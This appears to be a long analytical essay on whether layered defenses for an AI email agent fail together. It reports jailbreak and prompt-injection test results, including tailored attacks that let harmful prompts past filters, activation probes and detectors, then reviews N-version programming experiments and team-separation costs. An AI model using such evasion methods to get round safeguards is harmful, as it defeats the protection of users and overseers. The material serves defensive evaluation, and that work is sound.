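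The tests used two kinds of automated attack to try to get the model to answer the requests. Each attack took the safeguard into account and was repeated three times. An attempt counted as a success only if a separate grading model judged the answer harmful. The success rates on Vicuna were as follows:

| Safeguard | What it reads or changes | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 74% | 22% |
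| Likelihood filter | How predictable the model finds the wording | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly check | Surface features of the text | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Activations near the start of the network | 75% | 21% |
| Middle-layer probe | Activations in the middle of the network | 73% | 21% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds a fixed instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Altered copies | Runs four altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote | 65% | 19% |
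| Guard model | Judges the meaning of the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% |

Five of the seven defenses made no measurable difference against the first attack, even though they read or changed quite different things and would look diverse on a design diagram. The altered copies helped a little, and only the guard model, a separate language model that classifies harmful content, helped a lot.

### Which harmful requests get past each layer?

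Alotaibi and Ahmed measured overlap in three ways. The first compared which requests an attacker could get past each safeguard. The attack searched for a new prompt for each combination of safeguard and request. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the lists of successful requests to calculate φ, the failure correlation, which ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model.

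These values suggest a large overlap between the safeguards, but none is distinguishable from the agreement between repeated runs of the attack with no safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the first attack on undefended Vicuna, the successes in one run agreed with those in another at an average φ of 0.62, with the three comparisons ranging from 0.56 to 0.66. The highest value for any pair of safeguards exceeded that average by only 0.026.

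Most of the association came from differences in difficulty, since it is easier to get Vicuna to answer some harmful requests than others. The average φ for the 15 pairs was 0.585. It fell by 71%, to 0.171, after Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model. The reduction was smaller for the second attack on Vicuna (48%) and the first attack on Llama 2 (34%).

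The safeguards were therefore far from independent, but the experiment doesn't show that their failures overlap because of anything two particular safeguards have in common. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the safeguards to fail together because they all surround the same model. Their results don't rule this out, but difficulty alone explains most of the association.

The result doesn't depend on the grading model, which sometimes gave contradictory verdicts. One researcher labeled 618 responses by hand without seeing the model's verdicts, concentrating on the uncertain ones. With these labels, agreement between the undefended runs was 0.59, and no pair without the guard exceeded it.

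Pairs that included the guard had a φ between 0.01 and 0.11, but these low values are weak evidence of whether the other safeguards could stop what the guard misses. The guard let through 3% of attacks, and most of the others let through about 74%. With miss rates that far apart, φ can't be much higher than 0.1 even if the other safeguard fails on every attack that gets past the guard. The guard and the likelihood filter had a φ of 0.11, which is about as high as it could be for that pair.

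### Do two layers miss the same prompt?

To test whether any single prompt gets past two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts, 100 from the attack on each of the seven safeguards and 100 from the attack on the undefended model. They gave every prompt to every safeguard.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800 prompts. Their φ was exactly 1 because the model gave the same answers with either one as with no safeguard. The network detector that caught nothing had zero covariance because its record showed only whether it missed each attack, and it missed every one. Here, the record shows whether the model gave a harmful answer, and this varies because some prompts didn't produce one even without a safeguard.

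The token-anomaly check blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard 786. For 18 of the 21 pairs, Alotaibi and Ahmed could predict φ to within 0.04 from how closely each safeguard's results matched those of the undefended model alone. The overlap between two safeguards therefore mostly reflected whether those safeguards had any effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the undefended model in such tests, because otherwise two layers that do nothing can appear to share a weakness.

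Even the number of blocked prompts can be misleading. In the same test on Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but the results matched those of the undefended model almost perfectly (φ = 0.965) because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly check blocked only 295, but it stopped prompts that would have worked, so its φ was lower, at 0.520.

### What gets past the assembled stack?

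The company ultimately cares about attacks on the complete stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared two ways of estimating how often these attacks succeed. They attacked each layer separately and counted the requests that succeeded against all of them, and they also attacked the assembled stack.

With the six safeguards other than the guard combined, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with the 47% predicted from the separate tests. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five reduced successful attacks by about 7 percentage points, less than half the predicted reduction. None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than its stronger member alone. With all seven safeguards, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3% for the guard alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in 300 attempts.

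Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the layers. For the pairs, chance in the attack may be enough to explain it. Two undefended runs that each succeed on 74% of requests and agree at φ = 0.62 would both succeed on only about 67%:

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67.

Someone who combined those two runs would predict a rate 7 percentage points too low, even though there were no layers to interact. The gaps for the four pairs were between 7 and 9 points. The prediction was too optimistic either way, but on this explanation a company could get the same misleading result from layers that don't affect one another.

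Interactions between safeguards are clearer in the false alarms. The full stack refused 83 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some safeguards change the text or instructions that the model receives, and together they can cause refusals that none causes alone.

### Why an accurate probe stopped nothing

The middle-layer probe blocked none of the 300 prompts from the attack aimed at it, even though it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording and had an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

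The AUROC was measured on undisguised requests. The attack kept the harmful request but changed the prompt around it, which changed the activations and lowered the probe's score by an average of 66.4 points. The probe blocks prompts that score above −5.2, and the highest score among the attacked prompts was −10.5, so it blocked none of them.

The attack had searched for prompts that the probe would accept, but the probe did little better on the 700 shared prompts from attacks on other safeguards or on the undefended model, blocking only 30. Activations are a different representation of the prompt, but the prompt still determines them, so an attacker who controls the text has considerable control over the probe's input.

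The early-layer probe had mostly learned to detect a prompt's source or topic. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.64, but separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.87. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the main test, which used new material.

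### A second attack changes the ranking

The guard model cut the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, so a company that ran only this test might rely on the guard almost entirely. But the second attack succeeded against the guard 19% of the time, even though it tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. Across three runs of 100 requests, only the second attack got past the guard in 55 cases, only the first did in 6, and both did in 3.

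The second attack succeeded only 22% of the time without any safeguard, so the guard's improvement was small. The refusal prompt, which had made no difference to the first attack, cut the second one's success rate to 7%, though a longer search might have raised that figure. Each safeguard was strong against the attack where the other was weak, the pattern that tailored diversity requires. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested four pairs of safeguards, but none combined these two.

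The refusal prompt also made Vicuna refuse more harmless requests than it did without any safeguard. The rate rose from 8% to 39% in the main test, and from 16% to 86% in a larger sample chosen to provoke mistaken refusals.

The benefit of altered copies also depended on the target model. Given the same prompts from the attack on the undefended model, Vicuna gave harmful answers 76% of the time without a safeguard and 54% with altered copies. Llama 2 gave harmful answers 15% of the time without a safeguard and 17% with altered copies, so the copies gave no benefit there.

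These results come from tests of single-message jailbreaks on small models that are now several years old. They can't show how much an activation probe or an output check would help the email agent, which faces prompt injection. They do show that using a different input representation doesn't guarantee that a layer will be useful, and that a company should test a proposed layer against more than one kind of attack.

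### A smaller test on prompt injection

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes seven detection methods from other fields to supplement pattern filters and trained classifiers. Munirathinam's open-source tool now implements four of them, and three have test results. The first of these three compares a message's wording with known attacks, allowing for synonyms. The second looks for sudden changes of writing style within a document. The third tracks how often the same source sends messages that narrowly avoid detection.

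Pattern filters are not enough on their own. In tests on three outside collections, the tool's filters caught about 92% of attacks that openly told a model to ignore its instructions, but only about 37% of subtler attacks hidden in other text.

On a public collection with 60 attacks, the patterns caught 1, and adding the wording comparison raised the total to 14. The style detector added none because it ignores texts too short to analyze. On 30 attacks in longer, artificial documents, the patterns caught 24, and the wording comparison and the style detector each caught the other 6. Using both was no better than using one, even though one compares phrases with a list and the other measures style, because both responded to the same conspicuous commands in capital letters.

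Munirathinam wrote those documents knowing what the detectors measure, and later tested 50 others, 30 of them attacks whose hidden instructions matched the surrounding prose and 20 of them harmless. The style detector caught none of these attacks, so it added nothing to the tool's protection here, and it wrongly flagged 2 harmless documents. The whole tool, with its trained classifier switched off, caught 22 attacks and raised 2 false alarms.

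Tailoring attacks to a single detector reduced that detector's catches to zero, from 19 of 20 for the wording comparison and from 20 of 20 for the style detector. The full tool still caught all 20 attacks that had beaten the style detector, and it caught 14 of them with the classifier off. Munirathinam considers this partial support for combining detectors. The support is weak because the classifier flagged all 20 by itself and nobody had adapted the attacks to it, and the worst case for the full tool remains unknown.

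The tracker is more distinctive because it uses the history of attempts. In one test, ten messages from the same source each scored 0.65, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The tool then lowered the threshold for that source and blocked its next message, which scored 0.63, but allowed a message with the same score from another source. An attacker can't erase this history by rewording a message, but may be able to switch to a new address. This single test shows that the mechanism works as designed, but doesn't measure how many attacks it would stop in practice.

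### When layers disagree about what the input means

Layers that read an input differently can also create a weakness that neither has alone. Suppose the permission limit reads an unusually formatted address as inside the company, but the mail server reads it as outside. The spreadsheet would leave the company, even though each component might work correctly by its own interpretation.

This problem is well known in web security. MITRE, which maintains a public catalog of software weaknesses, says it can occur when web traffic passes through an intermediary on its way to a server. If the two interpret the same bytes as different sets of messages, an attacker can get a message to the server that the intermediary doesn't detect. MITRE says the cause is usually outdated or incompatible versions of the protocol.

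A gap appears when a layer approves one thing and the system does another. This is different from one layer seeing less than another. A judge that reads only the proposed action lacks the original email, but it can still be right about what the action is. The company can reduce the risk of a gap by converting each proposed action into one exact form, having every layer check that form, and carrying out only what they checked. The layers can then use different evidence about the action without disagreeing over what it is.

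Some engineers have deliberately made two interpretations differ and used the disagreement to detect attacks. In *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, Knight, Ammann and Santos treat unexpected differences between runs on re-expressed inputs as a sign of error. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues apply a similar idea to security by running several variants of a program on the same input and monitoring them for differences. An attacker then has to compromise every variant with the same input.

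People checked one calculation against another long before computers existed. *Redundant Computing for Security* (Evans, 2008) gives an early example from the work of the 18th-century astronomer Nevil Maskelyne. One person calculated positions at noon, another calculated positions at midnight, and a third compared their results.

In *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues show how representing data in different forms can produce a guarantee. They run two copies of a web server that store user ID numbers differently. The administrator's ID is the usual 0 in the first copy and 2,147,483,647 in the second. An attacker who overwrites the stored ID with 0 becomes the administrator in the first copy but a different user in the second. A monitor compares which user each ID refers to before either copy can act on it, and raises an alarm when they differ.

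The condition is that no stored value may mean the same thing in both copies. If D₁ and D₂ are the rules for decoding the value, then

D₁(x) ≠ D₂(x) for every x.

Ordinary re-expression only makes it likely that a second run will avoid a fault, because nobody knows in advance which inputs will fail. Here, the designers know exactly which change the attacker needs to make, and they build the two copies so that it can't be made in both at once. This guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows how the system works.

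However, this guarantee covers only attacks that overwrite all or part of the stored user number. The transformation also leaves one bit of the number unchanged, so an attacker who could alter that bit alone would escape detection. The two copies must also process the input identically until it reaches the stored number. Otherwise, an attacker might find an input that becomes a different value in each copy but has the same meaning in both.

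Designers can make sure that a number never identifies the same user in two copies of a server, but it is hard to see how they could ensure that an email that misleads one model won't mislead another.

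## Do separate teams make different mistakes?

Designers who can't guarantee a difference between layers can still give each layer to a separate team and hope that the teams make different mistakes. Software engineers have pursued this idea since the late 1970s, when Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, which Eckhardt and Lee later modeled. Separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give.

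Avizienis described the method's "fundamental conjecture" as the idea that versions written independently would be unlikely to contain similar errors. Engineers soon relied on this in real systems. By the mid-1980s, two programs controlled the Airbus A310's slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways used two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs' results differed. Some supporters also expected to save money on testing, and one proposal was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

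Voting tolerates fewer failures than layering, because a group of three versions fails when any two are wrong. The reliability of both depends on how often separately built components fail on the same input.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote nine programs at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The specification described part of an anti-missile system that reads radar points, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

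The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a carefully checked reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. They estimated that a million inputs represented about twenty years of use.

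The programs were very reliable individually. Six of the 27 never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the average program failed 702 times. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson calculated

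z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where n is the number of tests, K is the number on which two or more programs failed, and P is the probability of this under independence. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The actual value was 100.51.

Distance between the teams didn't prevent their programs from failing on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. The correlation between their failures, φ, is about 0.59, the highest value possible given their different failure rates.

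The same data also show why a second program can be worth having. When one program failed, another chosen at random was still right on the same input about 98% of the time. Its failure rate on those inputs, about 1.8%, was 26 times the average of 0.07%. With majority voting, the average group of three would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single program and about one if the three had failed independently.

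### What the programmers got wrong

The researchers found 45 faults, and by their preliminary count about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle could also be 180 degrees. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first failed whenever the second did.

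Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguous specification. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, as one would expect from the Eckhardt–Lee explanation. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, made several of the same mistakes as other participants.

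The task may have increased the overlap. Bishop points out that many of the program's results are true if any one of several checks succeeds. The other checks mask a faulty one unless they all come out false, which happens on the same inputs for every program. Even programs with unrelated internal errors will therefore tend to fail on the same inputs. Bishop considers the task something of a worst case in this respect, so the tenfold excess of shared failures may not apply to other software. But later experiments with aircraft software, which had little of this masking, still found dependent failures.

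### The critics' objections

Avizienis and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson hadn't tested N-version programming properly. They criticized the experiment's "casual programming process", its small scale, and what they saw as inadequate testing and poor isolation of the teams. Knight and Leveson answered each point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

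On quality, they noted that their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by one of the critics, though they conceded that he might have chosen difficult test cases. The 200 tests were only an entry check after the programmers had done their own testing. Their isolation rules matched those of the critics' latest experiment at UCLA, and some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart. Their programs averaged 554 lines and UCLA's Pascal version had 1,288, both far shorter than a medium-sized industrial program of 50,000 lines.

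In the UCLA experiment, six teams using six programming languages removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. This seemed to be better evidence against Knight and Leveson, but they replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two unrelated faults in different parts of two programs can cause failures on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested whether failures were independent.

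Knight and Leveson also questioned how different the UCLA programs really were. The 64-page UCLA specification dictated algorithms, variables and data structures, and the teams had to produce matching intermediate results at fixed points. Knight and Leveson's specification was six pages long and left these choices to the programmers. They added that a later NASA study, whose researchers included one of their critics, used a development method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

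This counters the claim that a stricter process makes failures independent, but such a process may still reduce shared faults. In Bishop's comparison, the Knight–Leveson programs had eight groups of similar faults, the largest affecting four programs. The UCLA experiment and a later one by the University of Iowa and Rockwell each had two groups, none affecting more than two programs. But those experiments had only six and twelve versions, so a fault had fewer chances to recur.

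### Later experiments found smaller gains than independence predicts

In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues analyzed the NASA study's twenty versions of an aerospace program, written by sixty programmers from four universities. According to Bishop, voting in groups of three reduced failures about fourfold on average. Figures in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a thirtyfold improvement, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. For the Iowa and Rockwell programs, Bishop reports an average improvement of about thirteenfold.

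The NASA groups differed widely. Between 60% and 80% of them masked every failure, depending on how the system was operating, while a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less.

In 2002, 17 years after the NASA teams, 34 teams of students in Hong Kong wrote the same aerospace program in a different programming language. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), found that the two groups had made some of the same mistakes. For example, eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams forgot to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits, even though the two groups could hardly have influenced each other.

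Only four of the Hong Kong programs failed in the final 100,000 tests. The overlap between the three that failed most often varied widely.

| Pair of programs | Failures of each | Shared failures, if independent | Actual shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 618 and 1,351 | about 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 2,760 and 1,351 | about 37 | 32 |
| 22 and 29 | 618 and 2,760 | about 17 | 0 |

One pair of programs failed together three times as often as independent programs would, while another pair never failed together. Team separation can't explain the difference, since all the teams worked separately.

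The specification was a common source of shared mistakes in other experiments. Bishop describes a project in Karlsruhe in which teams wrote reactor-shutdown software. Only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but these were hard to remove and made up 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In another project, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor-protection software so carefully that every fault found when the researchers compared the programs came from the specification. If the email agent's rules mistakenly allow any employee to receive salary data, both layers will allow it too, even if two careful teams build them.

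Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) review experiments like these in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* and write that diverse software is "on average" more reliable than a single version. Hatton goes further in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (1997), concluding that several diverse channels are significantly better than the best single program, especially where failures are expensive. Knight and Leveson are more cautious, pointing out that almost none of the university experiments compared N-version programming with spending the same money on better testing or formal verification.

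### Building separately and maintaining separately

These experiments tested programs soon after they were written, so they provide no evidence about years of updates by separate teams. Separate maintenance protects against different causes of failure than separate development does. Two judges from different vendors could still share an administrator, a password and an update system, while a company could have one team build two layers and separate teams maintain them.

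Faulty updates show what separate maintenance can add. Suppose an update disables each of two layers on 1% of days, so that it misses every attack, and that on other days each layer independently misses 10%. Each layer then misses 10.9% of attacks overall. If the two teams' bad updates are independent, the joint miss rate is

(0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01)² ≈ 1.2%.

If one shared update disables both layers on the same days, the joint miss rate is

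0.99 × 0.10² + 0.01 ≈ 2.0%.

The difference is much larger for an attacker who can wait for a day when both layers are down, when any attack succeeds. That happens three or four days a year with a shared update, but only about one day in 27 years with separate updates.

Other shared resources create similar risks. If both layers use the same code library to read attachments, a flaw in it could let the same malicious file past both. An attacker who steals the password to a shared management account could switch off both layers, as could a dishonest employee with access to both. Separate accounts and staff would force the attacker to steal a second password or the employee to recruit an accomplice. These advantages remain even if the teams think alike and both layers miss the same persuasive emails.

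A shared test set helps both teams remove the shared faults it reveals, but also encourages them to overlook the same untested cases. Testing each program more won't necessarily find the faults that remain. According to Knight and Leveson, a 1988 study of eight programs by Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same things as people who write programs.

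Decisions that make separately written versions easier to operate together can also make them more alike. The UCLA system could repair a failed version by copying in values from the others, which required every version to store the same internal variables. After one team added its own variables and caused a disagreement, the researchers proposed a rule against doing so. The project had also ruled out using different algorithms because they might cause timing problems and it would be difficult to prove that they would give matching results.

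Separate teams still benefit from some communication. In the stricter form of N-version programming that Bishop describes, the coordinator checks that every team acts on corrections to the specification. UCLA's two shared specification faults resulted from illegible text and a failure to respond to a change, so better communication might have prevented them. After an attack on the email agent, the company could tell both teams how the attack worked and let each write its own fix. Giving both teams the same patch would be faster, but any mistake in it would affect both layers.

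### AI models in place of teams

Coding agents, which use a language model to write and test software, have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used these agents to repeat the Knight–Leveson experiment. They made 69 attempts using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the attempts passed the 200 entry tests.

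Of these 48 versions, 27 never failed on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 that independence predicts. This excess is smaller than the tenfold excess among the students' programs, but the comparison is misleading because the statistic counts an input once whether two or twenty versions fail on it.

The published counts imply that the same 18 versions failed on 419 of those inputs. When one AI version failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 15% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the students' programs. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different test inputs and reference programs, but it suggests that the AI versions had more concentrated weaknesses.

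The main shared mistake was in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points could fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Changing the agent or the language often didn't change which inputs caused failures. Among versions that failed at least once, 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages. However, none of the versions from OpenAI's Codex failed.

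Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of groups never failed. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But one version, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the total, and any two better versions could outvote it on most inputs. The published counts imply that without that version, voting would reduce the average only from about 173 failures to 123.

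Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then looked at which other tests the remaining programs failed. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs for the same problem shared significantly more failures than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, this rose to 71.8%.

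They then measured how much of the benefit of independence voting achieved:

share of gain achieved = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability if independent − average reliability of one program).

A value of 100% would mean that voting worked as well as it would with independent programs, and 0% that it added nothing.

| Programs in the group | Voting among three | Voting among five |
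|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
| From the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| In the same language | 37% | 37% |
| With the same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |

Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, while programs that failed independently would have reached roughly 0.95. Using different models helped far more than changing the language or prompt, and the best combination of two models achieved 69% of the possible gain. But no combination beat the most reliable model alone, which scored 0.98. Adding programs from the next best partner lowered the result to 0.97, because weaker programs can outvote a stronger one.

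Programs can also fail different tests for the same reason. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, which depended on how values were arranged on a grid, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, and ignoring the arrangement. Two such programs could look diverse in testing, but an attacker who understood the mistake might find one input that defeats both.

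These results probably overstate how much of the overlap comes from similarities between models. The calculation for independent programs treats tests within each broad category as equally difficult, so some shared failures may reflect hard tests. The study also left out the largest frontier models, and it is unclear whether newer models would overlap more or less. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, but an earlier study by Goel and others found that errors became more alike as models became more capable.

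### Separate teams that use the same model

Two teams in different companies may now ask the same AI model to write their code or look for attacks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that this breaks the usual link between separate organizations and different mistakes. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard, requires an independent reviewer of software to be technically, managerially and financially separate from its developer. Two companies could meet all three conditions while using the same model, or different models trained on much the same data.

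Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence for each pair of builder and reviewer with a ratio:

ρ = (reviewer's miss rate on the builder's own flaws) / (reviewer's miss rate on flaws planted independently).

A value of 1 means the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the builder's, and a higher value means the reviewer is unusually likely to miss the builder's mistakes. Suppose one model writes the email agent's permission rules and another reviews them. If the reviewer misses 10% of planted flaws but 30% of the first model's own, ρ is 3. A company that tested the reviewer only on planted flaws would underestimate the number of flaws that get through by a factor of three.

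The ratio could also be high because the builder's flaws are harder for anyone to find than the planted ones. Giving both sets of flaws to an unrelated reviewer would help separate the two explanations. Ghanem hypothesizes that AI systems building, defending and testing software will fail together, but reports no new measurements.

Replacing one of the models with a person doesn't guarantee independence. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict first may adopt its assumptions, so Ghanem recommends that reviewers form their own judgment before seeing it. He also recommends remeasuring ρ whenever a model changes, because a vendor's update can make two layers more alike even when neither team has changed anything.

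## What it costs to keep teams and processes separate

A company that gives each layer its own team pays for the separation every year, even if both layers end up missing the same attacks. It first pays to do the same work twice, and later to run two sets of releases, accounts and procedures.

### Building and reviewing everything twice

N independent versions of a program traditionally cost around N times as much as one, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 post on the blog Shape of Code. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) also count the effort of coordinating the teams and subtract what the project saves on activities such as testing, but they give no figures for these costs.

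Coordinating separate teams takes a lot of work when the specification is unclear. Bishop reports that teams in the NASA study asked an average of 150 questions each, or about 3,000 for all twenty teams. In the later Iowa and Rockwell experiment, the average was 11.

Having separate versions makes testing cheaper, which recovers some of the extra cost. In back-to-back testing, engineers run the same inputs through every version and investigate any disagreement, so they don't have to work out the right answer to each test beforehand. Researchers found 31 of 33 faults this way in a set of reactor-protection programs. In programs written to the Knight–Leveson specification, the method found 18 of 27 faults, as many as more laborious methods did. The company could compare two judges in the same way, but it would miss any mistake that both made on the same test.

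### Running two layers after release

The N-version experiments provide no figures for the costs of patching, passwords, incident response or ownership, so a company has to estimate them from its own records.

Separate release cycles mean more testing. If two teams each release their layer monthly, on different dates, the stack changes 24 times a year instead of 12, and the company has to test the whole stack twice as often. Separate schedules can help in an emergency, though, because an attack that has to pass both layers stops working as soon as either team patches its layer.

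Each team also needs its own administrator accounts, build system and monitoring, and someone on call at night. A small company may not have enough security staff for this. If it let one person cover both layers overnight, the teams would be separate only during office hours.

Incident response is likely to be slower because investigators have to combine two sets of logs and talk to two teams, neither of which knows the whole system. Ownership is also less clear, because either team could have stopped an attack that gets past both layers, so each can reasonably see it as the other's problem. The company could make one person responsible for the joint miss rate without letting that person change either layer.

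### False alarms and delay

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured the delay from adding four defenses to a system of six cooperating AI agents. Signing each message between agents took 3 milliseconds and checking its contents took 12, so a task with 15 messages took 225 milliseconds (4.7%) longer. The other two defenses added no delay, since one is a set of fixed permissions and the other runs in the background. A judge that reads and reasons about each action would probably add more delay.

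The classifier that checks messages has a false alarm rate of 2.3%. If it errs independently at that rate on each of 15 messages, about 30% of harmless tasks would trigger at least one false alarm.

A single team running the same layers would cause the same delay and false alarms. Separate teams may find it harder to notice the total, because each sees only what its own layer blocks. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, which together refused 83% of harmless requests, although separate measurements had predicted 60%.

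### What to separate

Littlewood and Strigini use the term "diversity-seeking decision" for anything a manager does in the hope that two versions will fail on different inputs. They consider separate development the most basic of these decisions and, in some projects, perhaps the most effective. Separate development keeps one team's misunderstandings from spreading to the other, and it stops the teams from settling on the same design because it seems best.

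Separating teams does little to protect against mistakes that almost everyone makes. If 90% of teams would make a certain mistake, two separate teams would both make it 81% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini say nobody knows how many projects have mistakes this common. If managers suspect such a mistake, they need to give the teams different tasks or methods.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest adopting every further measure that is cheap, plausibly useful and free of obvious side effects. Managers can then spend what remains on the stage of work that worries them most, or spread it widely if they don't know where the main threat is. The table gives their view of several measures, with possible equivalents for the email agent.

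| Measure | Cost and likely value | Equivalent for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid direct contact between teams | Requires duplicated work, but most other measures depend on it | Different staff for each layer |
| Express the same requirements in different ways | Often cheap | Give one team written rules and the other worked examples |
| Use different purchased components | Fairly cheap, and important because buyers can't fix the design faults in them | Run the layers on different operating systems |
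| Require different behavior | More design work, but probably the best protection | Pair a permission limit with a judge |
| Choose staff with different personalities | Hard to arrange, and experiments have shown no benefit | None worth trying |

Differences introduced early tend to carry through to later work. Two teams with different high-level designs will face different coding problems, so asking them to use different coding styles may add little. But early differences cost more, because the teams have to duplicate every later stage.

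Making one team work badly is a poor way to make it different from the other. Littlewood and Strigini recommend removing any weakness that a team can lose without also losing a strength. The company shouldn't deny one team code reviews just because the other has them. The choice is harder if the company has only two expert reviewers, each with a different specialty. Assigning one to each layer keeps the teams separate, but each layer then lacks the other reviewer's knowledge.

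### What the teams have to share

Both teams need the same basic requirements and any corrections to them. In the NASA study, the coordinators sent every question and its answer to all the teams. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this could spread one programmer's view of the problem to everyone else. They would have the manager answer each question privately and, if the specification needs to change, send out only the change.

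Incident reports need similar care because a second team that reads the first team's theory of why its layer failed may look for the same weakness and overlook a different one in its own layer.

Boeing had separate teams write software for its 7J7 aircraft, but found that constant questions between the programmers and the people responsible for the requirements had "irreparably undermined the independence of the three teams". Boeing gave this need for communication as its main reason for not using diverse software in the 777, although the 777 did use different processors.

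Littlewood and Strigini think Boeing may have drawn the wrong conclusion. By questioning the same requirements, the three teams had presumably made them clearer and so improved every version. Boeing wanted a reliable aircraft, and separating the teams was only a means of getting one. On this view, a company should limit communication that spreads one team's assumptions, but not discourage questions that expose mistakes in the requirements.

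### Several versions or one good version?

The money for a second team could instead pay for better work on a single layer. Hatton, who favors several versions, argued that their advantage grows as the required reliability rises. Littlewood and colleagues tested this claim on data from two experiments.

In the Knight–Leveson data, voting among three programs reduced failures 19-fold on average. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the nine worst programs to imitate a better development process, the reduction rose to 47-fold. This supports Hatton's argument, but the trend was uneven, since removing only the four worst programs lowered the reduction to 7-fold.

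The NASA programs showed roughly the opposite pattern. In the operating state where the average program failed 38 times in a million, voting only about halved failures. In a state where it failed about 6,400 times in a million, voting cut failures by a factor of 64. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. But because the results conflict, a company can't assume several versions will always be better value.

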